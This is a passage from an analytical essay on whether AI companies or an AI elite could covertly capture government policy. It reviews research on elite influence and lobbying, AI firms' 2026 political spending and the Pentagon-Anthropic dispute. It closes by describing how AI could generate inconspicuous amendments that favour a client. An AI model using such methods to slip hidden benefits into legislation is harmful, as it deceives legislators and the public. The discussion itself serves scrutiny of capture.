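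The rich did somewhat better than the middle class at getting changes made. Changes that the rich favoured and the middle class opposed passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that the middle class favoured and the rich opposed.

The same data could show the middle having almost no influence yet winning nearly half its disagreements with the rich, partly because the two teams measured different things. Branham and colleagues looked at which side of 50% each group's support was on, whereas Gilens and Page looked at how strong that support was. Even when majorities of both groups agreed, a proposal was about ten percentage points more likely to pass if the rich liked it more than the middle did. Gilens and Page's model captures that difference, which a count of wins in disagreements misses.

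Bashir (2015) doubted that the model could separate the influence of the two groups, because middle-income and affluent citizens so often want the same policies. He tested Gilens and Page's method on simulated data in which he set middle-income citizens' influence at a little over half that of the affluent. In more than a fifth of his trials, the method's estimate of middle-income influence was still almost zero.

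He also pointed out that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that proposals neither income group favoured still passed 23% of the time. Much of what moves policy is therefore missing from the model, possibly including party politics, accident, or pressure from groups too small to show up in a poll.

Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that because the affluent and the middle class largely agree, policy would end up about where the middle class wanted it even if politicians listened only to the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that such a coincidence is not enough for democracy. He reported that affluent people were twice as likely as the middle class to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns responded in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison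 used only 5.1% of the data, and that closing the gap would have changed about 20 policy outcomes in more than two decades.

Gilens and Enns can both be right, since Gilens is concerned with who has power and Enns with what people get. The distinction matters for hidden capture because insiders who happened to want what most voters wanted could control a government without any sign of it in data like these. Voters would lose out only when their interests differed from the insiders'.

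### A newer challenge

Gilens had tried in earlier work to get around the problem of agreement between income groups by studying only proposals on which they differed by more than ten percentage points. In May 2026, Enns published a broader criticism, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, which showed that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data vanishes in the combined data.

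In both sets of proposals in the invented figures below, the chance of passing rises by ten points when support among the poor rises by 20 points. But the proposals that the rich like more start with a higher chance of passing.

| Support among the poor | Pass rate, proposals the rich like more | Pass rate, proposals the poor like more | Pass rate, both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | none in this set | 30% |
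| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | none in this set | 30% | 30% |

If the two sets are the same size, the combined rate is 30% at every level of support, so the poor seem to have no influence.

Gilens's data had this pattern, and once Enns allowed for the different starting levels, the estimated response of policy to people at the 10th income percentile rose from 0.02 to 0.33, while the response to the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He warned against concluding that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. When he simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, his corrected method still showed them having influence, because their views are so similar to those of the affluent. He also argued that the 2014 model depends too heavily on an uncertain estimate of survey error. He thinks these data cannot show which income group the government follows. When he treated the public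 as a single group, public opinion and business groups both predicted policy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

In the exchange *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned Enns about how much this changes. Gelman noted that proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more than the poor do, which sounded to him close to the usual view. Enns doubted that this pattern benefits the affluent, because it also applies to proposals that most of them oppose. In 1986, for example, 17% of affluent people and 6% of poor people supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The 83% of affluent people who did not support the cut would have had little reason to welcome a better chance of it passing.

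They agreed that the surveys reveal little about the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of a family of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page thought their results probably understated the influence of the truly wealthy, and Gelman found it hard to imagine that influence does not rise steeply towards the top. They may well be right, but surveys of households at the 90th percentile cannot establish it. The AI elite is far smaller and richer than any income class in this research.

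Which groups get the policies they want also seems to depend on who is in office. In *Which groups win policy under each party?*, a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington policy institute, Agustin Markarian discussed a recent study he wrote with three others. It showed that different groups get their way under Democrats and Republicans. If elections change who wins, no single group of insiders controls everything.

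Supporters of the elite view reply that counting wins misses the most important kind of power. The sociologist William Domhoff, in *The Class-Domination Theory of Power*, argues that the owners of large businesses and property dominate the US government, meaning that they set the terms on which everyone else must operate. He accepts that voters and organised workers sometimes beat them. He would judge a group's power by three signs: who benefits, who holds office and who wins disputes. He wants all three to agree, because a group can benefit from a policy without having caused it. He also admits that parts of a decision may stay hidden from researchers. In his account, businesses work separately on most issues and combine on a few general ones, such as taxes and labour law, a pattern that could apply to AI companies.

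### What lobbying money buys

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a book by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, tracks 98 issues over four years, chosen at random from those that lobbyists in Washington were working on. The team interviewed lobbyists on the different sides, officials and congressional staff, and added up each side's resources. According to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change*, these included members, budgets, staff, hired lobbyists and campaign money.

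Sixty per cent of the lobbying campaigns studied failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The researchers wrote in Good Authority that business groups and citizen groups did equally well when they opposed each other. One reason, according to *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, is that rich and poor organisations typically worked together on each side, so the groups with the most money often did not win.

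The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let multinational companies bring foreign profits home for a limited time and pay tax on only 15% of them, which cut the effective rate from 35% to 5.25%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared the tax that companies saved with what they had spent lobbying for the provision. According to AMERICAblog's *Brace yourself for this news, but paying lobbyists pays off* (2009), 93 firms spent up to $282.7 million and saved $62.5 billion, or about $220 for every dollar spent. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

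Those figures are the benefit divided by the spending, and they don't measure how much of the benefit the lobbying caused. Companies that had not lobbied could use the tax break too, and Congress might have passed it with half the lobbying. The researchers also chose a campaign that had succeeded. If 100 campaigns each cost the same, and one returned $220 per dollar while the rest returned nothing, the average return would be $2.20 per dollar. Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knows whether the result is typical, because the value of what lobbying brings in is usually impossible to measure.

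Other researchers have looked for more cautious estimates. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) uses a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of extra lobbying on the same tax break, and finds a return about one-seventh as large. Sonecon's *Political Contributions and Their Effect on Shareholders* (2012) cites a study of tax benefits in general, which covered many industries instead of starting from one successful campaign. In January 2006, the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, which gave investors reason to expect lobbying to become less effective. *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying* (Borisov, Goldman and Gupta, 2014) finds that firms that had lobbied more then lost more stock market value.

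| Source | What the researchers measured | Estimate per $1 of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Tax saved under the 2004 law, divided by spending on lobbying | More than $220 |
| Chen and colleagues | Extra tax saved under the same law with extra lobbying, for the median firm | About $32 |
| Study cited by Sonecon | New tax benefits for the average lobbying firm | $6 to $20 |
| Borisov and colleagues | Market value lost after Abramoff's plea | About $12 |

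Even the lower figures would be remarkable returns on an ordinary investment, yet companies spend little on lobbying. All organisations together reported $3.47 billion of direct lobbying in 2009, according to *Business of America is Lobbying* (2012), a small fraction of what the 2004 tax break alone saved. If another dollar reliably returned even $12, companies should be spending far more. The next dollar probably achieves much less than the average one, because repeating an argument to the same legislator eventually has little effect.

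Reported spending is also incomplete, which would make the returns look too high. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, include charitable giving, anonymous political donations and mobilising employees among the ways large companies exert influence. Nagaraj, who used movement data from 179 million smartphones to look for firms' undisclosed lobbying, notes that companies can stay below registration thresholds.

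### Why both findings can be true

Money can be a poor predictor of who wins big policy fights and still bring large rewards elsewhere, because most issues draw little lobbying. Baumgartner and Leech found that the busiest 5% of issues attracted more than 45% of all lobbying in Washington, while the quieter half attracted less than 3%. An extra million dollars changes little on a busy issue, where opponents answer every argument, but a company lobbying on a quiet issue may be the only outsider who has read the draft.

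Both large studies mostly miss issues that attract little attention. Baumgartner's team found their issues by asking lobbyists what they were working on, so a fight involving hundreds of lobbyists was more likely to come up than a clause that only one was working on. Gilens and Page could include only questions important enough for a national poll. They acknowledge that their data contain too few special tax breaks for one or two firms, and that a group might often get its way unopposed on such matters.

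The 2004 tax break falls somewhere in between, because it was technical but newspapers covered it and hundreds of companies used it. It therefore does not prove that influence is greatest where attention is lowest. That claim rests more on Olson's reasoning and on gaps in the big studies than on direct measurement, because quiet successes are hard to count. A clause may also go unopposed because it does no harm.

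Insiders also have an advantage when they want to stop a policy, as Apex does in Hadshar's story, because blocking a measure is easier than passing one. American lawmaking has many stages, and a bill can die at any of them. In Gilens and Page's data, even proposals with the support of 80% of the public passed only about 43% of the time. Most of the active interest groups opposed the proposed change in 55% of cases and supported it in only 36%. Because proposals fail so often, one that insiders blocked would look like an ordinary failure.

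### Laws written for one beneficiary

The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 shows how openly a legislature can pass a provision for a single beneficiary without naming it. The act cut tax rates and paid for the cuts by abolishing many tax breaks. This was unfair to companies that had already started projects expecting the old breaks to continue, so Congress wrote transition rules that let certain taxpayers keep the old treatment for a time.

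Many of these rules applied to only one taxpayer. One was for a company incorporated on 13 June 1917 that had its main place of business in Bartlesville, Oklahoma. The company could only be Phillips Petroleum. Another was for a car manufacturer incorporated in Delaware on 13 October 1916, which fits General Motors.

The act contained hundreds of transition rules, which were officially estimated to cost more than $10 billion. Members of Congress could use them to help local employers, and the bill's managers had reason to agree because a member who had won such a rule was more likely to vote for the whole bill. Donald Barlett and James Steele, reporters at *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, spent 15 months working out who had benefited. Their series appeared in 1988, about a year and a half after the act became law. The text had always been public, but few people had the time and records needed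 to decode it. AI might now make that work much easier.

Some of the rules were probably fair to companies that had relied on the old law, so a narrow clause does not by itself prove capture. A clause known for its link to one company may also benefit others. For example, the provision that American campaigners called the "GE loophole" let multinationals postpone US tax on some financial income earned abroad. Americans for Tax Fairness' *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the GE Loophole* identified General Electric as the most active lobbyist for it, but Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and several insurers also lobbied for it. The provision was temporary at first, but Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2015.

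The political scientist Amy McKay has studied how small insertions, which she calls microlegislation, get into bills. In *Buying Amendments?* (2020), she compared what lobbying groups had asked of the Senate Finance Committee with the amendments that senators proposed to the health-care bill that became law in 2010. Senators were more likely to propose what a group wanted if its lobbyists had contributed to their campaigns. The contributions may not have caused this, since lobbyists tend to give to senators who already agree with them. Many proposed amendments also never become law. But the link is easier to see in proposed amendments than in final votes, where party loyalty and public attention leave donors much less room for influence.

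Congress has since made the crudest version harder to hide. A rule that the House of Representatives adopted in 2007 requires a bill to come with a list of any special tax benefits that go to ten or fewer beneficiaries, or a statement that it has none. The list does not have to include a tax benefit shared by more than ten companies, or a safety standard or licensing condition that only one company can meet.

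## How much political influence do AI companies have now?

AI developers now try to influence politics in most of the ways that large American industries do. They employ lobbyists, pay for election campaigns and write draft laws, and people move between the industry and government. Anthropic and OpenAI did very little of this a few years ago, but their political operations have grown fast. However, the companies often want opposite things, and in 2026 the US government punished one of them for refusing its terms.

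### Lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record spending on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, at $1.6 million and $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both broke their records in the second quarter, with $1.97 million and $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026), and again in the third, with $2.11 million and $1.53 million. The chipmaker Nvidia reported $2.15 million that quarter, which brought the total for the three companies to $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two used the one in the lobbying statute.

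These are ordinary sums for Washington. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). The older companies also have far more lobbyists. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI early in the year, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them.

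The filings also show that in the third quarter Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, export controls on AI technology, and a bill to make data-centre developers pay electricity costs that households now pay. OpenAI's topics included copyright, security testing of frontier models, and protection from antitrust law for competitors that share information with each other.

The effect of the companies' political spending is harder to judge. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times in July that the companies had clearly lost their fight to have Congress stop the states from regulating AI. But she thought they had still had a good quarter, because little else had changed. She credits their lobbying for the government's preference for soft signals over enforceable rules. She may be right, but the Trump administration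 already favoured light regulation, so the lobbying may not have changed much.

The policy analyst Gregory Allen said that even written policy tends to resemble a letter to one company rather than a rule that applies to everyone, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of the same reporting. This could make hidden capture harder to detect, because outsiders can compare how a general rule treats different firms but may never see a letter.

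### The 2026 midterms

The industry spent much more on the November 2026 congressional elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees took opposite sides on regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
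| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Anthropic contributed about $40 million of the Public First money, roughly seven times what it reported spending on lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

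Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won without it. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept of spending up to late October. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, the contests in which parties choose their candidates, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

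Their biggest clash was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the state's AI regulation law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. The result might frighten other legislators who are thinking of regulating AI. But Leading the Future also lost some of its support as a result. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

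By November, association with the AI industry had become a handicap in many places. Two committees that favour light regulation spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Even winning candidates did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

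Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about four times as much as the two networks combined. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of this supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Musk has many business and political interests, so it would be a mistake to count this as spending on AI policy, but it does show that one member of the AI elite can outspend a whole industry lobby and still lose.

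Leading the Future may not need to win many elections to block new federal rules, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. But its donors want a national law that overrides state laws, and that would need 60 votes too. A 2025 attempt to bar states from regulating AI could not win even 50, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

### People who move between companies and government

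Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs, later advised the French AI developer Mistral and held shares in it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found ten prominent cases of people taking conflicting roles in government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

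People move between the AI industry and government in both directions. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) reports that Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's main donors, was advising President Trump on technology policy in 2025. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, run Public First. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, to work on offensive cyber operations.

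Governments need people who understand AI, and many of those people work for AI companies. An official who owns shares in a company they regulate has a much clearer conflict of interest than an engineer at a security agency, who may have no say over policy.

### What two studies of capture can tell us

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts worked in American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two were current or former congressional staff, and a few were European. The team did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They gave the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

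Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers pay attention to. Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers whom policymakers consult, for example by funding them, came up in 10. Experts in nine interviews mentioned managing the information that reaches officials. Seven interviews included the status of industry figures among policymakers, and seven included influence over the media.

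Most of these experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, whereas Stigler saw industries seeking barriers against competitors. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest, and there was little policy to judge. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might have disagreed about whether a particular law served the public.

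Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture. They had compiled the list from earlier research and the notes of seven experts, who met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. The team collected 25 of the articles itself and picked the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. It found 249 instances of the mechanisms, in 89 of the articles. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is needless red tape.

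These numbers depend heavily on how the team chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team collected itself but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people labelled each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single mechanism until they discussed it. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes hyping a technology and disregarding existing laws, including copyright and privacy laws, even though a company that breaks copyright law has not changed the rules.

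Interviews can uncover methods that leave no public record, and coding news stories can show which tactics reporters describe and the arguments that accompany them. Neither study compared a law with what legislators would have passed without the companies' influence, so neither measures how much the companies changed any law. Wei's interviews also took place before the industry's big increase in political spending, so the experts' view that capture had not happened may be out of date.

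### Rivals that sometimes agree

Leaders of AI companies often disagree about policy, whereas members of a single AI elite quietly directing it would presumably want roughly the same policies. When Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce supported it on behalf of hundreds of businesses, and OpenAI proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, as CNA reported in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He asked for a national standard that would make developers disclose how they test their models.

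Brennan and colleagues were not much reassured by this. They feared that Congress would adopt a weak federal standard written by the industry and use it to block stricter state laws. In that case, a public quarrel between companies could hide the fact that every option under consideration suited them. They cited as a precedent Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported and which was much weaker than the ban on police use that many campaigners wanted.

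The companies can also act together despite fierce competition. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding". But the companies did all this publicly, and it is much easier to agree on a public statement than to share a secret that could send people to prison.

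### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for binding federal legislation. Under it, developers would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet set safety thresholds before going further.

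David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but the makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

The argument about fixed costs is sound but incomplete. Suppose the audits and reports cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, one with $500 million would spend 10%, and a start-up with $20 million would have to close. Established companies might therefore welcome such a law.

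But the argument holds only if the law covers small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's own framework, published in June 2026, would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt the small custom models that worry Sacks. A well-funded challenger that spends more than $1 billion a year on research but has hardly any revenue yet would have the most to fear, and is also the most likely to threaten Anthropic.

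Sacks had made a broader case in September, and Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces it. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI together dominate frontier AI, so they could slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law to form a cartel. He also doubted the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei had suggested as an inspector, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, added that a federal approval process could hold back Meta, whose freely available models compete with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

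Amodei's defenders can point to parts of the plan that would hurt Anthropic. It would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. It would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". A company seeking a convenient federal standard would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no law required it to. Sacks asks why the companies don't just slow down. Amodei answers that only a law can bind everyone, and that a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one.

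The waiting period could hurt Anthropic if it applied only to the most capable models, because it would slow the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. If it applied to every developer, it could help Anthropic, which is near the top, because it would tend to preserve the existing ranking.

Others object that the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei rejects even a pause, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The blogger thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that its tests and audits would constrain a company that wanted to game them.

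Amodei may sincerely fear what his company is building and also benefit from the rules he proposes, so establishing his motives would not show whether the proposed law is good. His plan has not produced capture so far, because capture as Wei and colleagues define it requires a harmful policy, and Congress has not adopted the plan. There were still no new laws when VandeHei and Allen wrote in December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. Amodei has also urged Congress to act in published essays, which a group that secretly controlled Congress would not need to do.

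### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The companies' dispute with the state has been harsher than their disputes with each other. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and held a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

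After negotiations failed, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in that case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that it did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

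The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product that the government uses. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might not act when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

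Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case over the supply chain label. It argued that the ruling would let the government treat almost any contractor the same way, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

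The government had other ways to pressure AI companies. In the spring the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to offer its restricted Mythos model to about 120 companies instead of about 50, partly because it feared having too little capacity left for its own use, according to thezvi, in *AI #166*. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The administration later lifted those limits but also asked OpenAI to delay a release, according to Kommersant's *FT* (2026).

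Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, criticise them publicly and win in one court, but it could not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's terms. Competition among developers strengthened the government's position, because the Pentagon could drop Anthropic and use other suppliers. Google, for example, agreed in April to allow all lawful uses of its models and to change their safety barriers on request. If one company were far ahead of all the others, as Apex is in Hadshar's story, the government would lose much more by excluding it. There was a hint of this in 2026, when other parts of the government kept using Anthropic's Mythos widely while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk.

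The dispute is good evidence that AI companies did not control the executive branch in 2026. It is much weaker evidence against the wider claim about an AI elite, because that elite includes senior officials. When a government can make developers remove limits on how it uses their models, the few officials in charge gain power that they too could abuse.

### What the public record leaves out

Most of what we know about this influence comes from filings, court papers and public arguments, but these sources leave gaps. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can pay for advertisements on political issues without naming its donors, and according to HR NEWS, the groups calling for tougher rules also have a transparency problem. Lobbying reports list topics and totals, but not the wording a company gives to congressional staff.

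In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *AI #191*, thezvi described it as similar to but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, an existing proposal, and thought Anthropic's first attempts to explain itself had made matters worse. Lobbyists often give legislators draft bills, which is legal, and the staff who received this one presumably knew where it came from. But voters and rival companies could not object to a text they had not seen, and if Congress had passed something like it without the leak, few people would have known who wrote the first version.

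The leak is the closest thing to hidden capture in the 2026 record, and it concerns a bill that had not become law. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported the same month that the AI industry's leaders were becoming a serious political liability. The industry's documented influence is extensive and mostly visible, and rival companies, voters and the government have all frustrated it.

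## What could advanced AI add to the means of influence?

In 2026, AI companies tried to influence policy mostly with methods that oil and drug companies also use. Their technology could add new ones by doing the work of lobbyists and lawyers for very little money and by arguing with voters and officials individually. A company could also keep for itself a model far stronger than anyone else's. A government that got most of its income from a few AI firms might have less reason to listen to its citizens. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on thousands of people, but the argument about government income is based on comparisons with oil states, because no country yet depends on taxes from AI.

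### Cheap expert labour

A company that wants to shape many small provisions needs people to read bills, work out how each would affect its business, draft more favorable wording and find a legislator to propose it. Skilled people are expensive, so even large firms concentrate on the few bills that matter most. A capable AI model could do most of the reading, analysis and drafting for every bill in every legislature.

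Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, built an early automated lobbyist. He gave a language model a bill's title and summary and a company's description of its business from its annual filing, then had it predict whether the bill might affect the company and explain why. If the model answered yes, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. Nay scored the predictions on 485 pairs of companies and bills. Always answering "not relevant" would have been right 70.9% of the time, so a useful model had to beat that. His models are now several generations old, and current ones can read whole bills.

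Nay's program reacted to bills that other people had written. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes a system for finding small changes to a bill that would greatly benefit a client. A language model could generate millions of amendments and predict whether a human reader would notice their significance. An economic model would estimate each amendment's value to the client, and the system would keep the few that were profitable and inconspicuous. A model of the legislature, trained on past votes and donations, would then identify which members to approach.

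As an invented example of what such a search might find, suppose a bill gives a 10% tax credit for data centres "completed" before 2030, and an amendment changes the word to "begun". A company with a $10 billion site that it could start in 2029 and finish in 2032 would gain $1 billion, though to most readers the amendment would look like a minor wording fix.

Lobbyists promoted bills with hidden commercial motives long before AI. Schneier and Sanders mention a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data, which appealed to people who cared about privacy. Microsoft's lobbyists had asked for the bill to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. AI would make such lobbying cheaper and extend it to places lobbyists now neglect, such as state and city legislatures, where a seat may cost only tens of thousands of dollars to win.

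Tax law gives some evidence that models can find legal gaps that experts have missed. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether the best models of the time could check strategies for reducing US taxes, complete partial ones and invent new ones. One model came up with a strategy that appeared to be new. Finding a gap in an existing law and creating one in a new law both require working out how a few words will interact with thousands of pages of other rules, though creating one also requires getting a legislature to pass it.

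AI-written text can also enter a law without any change in procedure. It takes only one legislator or aide who uses a model while drafting (Sanders and Schneier, 2025, *AI Will Write Complex Laws*). In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a harmless ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it had not told his colleagues that ChatGPT wrote the text, and revealed this only after it passed.

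The main objection is that opponents can use the same tools. Blair-Stanek and colleagues hope that tax agencies will use models to find abusive schemes before wealthy taxpayers do. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, to list every ambiguity in 20 much-debated Greek laws. It flagged 312. Many may be harmless, since an unclear phrase need not favour anyone, but a newspaper or a small charity could now afford such a check. In a 2024 test with much older models, described in *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues found that AI critics often, but not always, identified the company that an amendment secretly favoured.

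Cheap monitoring might help the weaker side more, because large companies can already pay experts to read bills. The households in Olson's example had no good reason to fight the import rule, but a consumer group that could check every bill for a few dollars might find the rule and publicise it.

Even with equal tools, the company has some advantages. It knows its own plans, whereas a checker who has never heard of the planned data centre has no reason to suspect the word "begun". It can also choose when to seek the change. Suppose a 1,000-clause budget bill contains one such clause, and a checking program catches 90% of bad clauses but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The program would probably flag the bad clause along with about 50 harmless ones, and someone would have to investigate them all. That would take far less than the 15 months that Barlett and Steele spent on the 1986 tax act,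 but it might still take too long if the final text appeared the night before the vote. Schneier and Sanders add that even when legislators notice a clause like this, they find it hard to reject a budget over it, because the government needs a budget.

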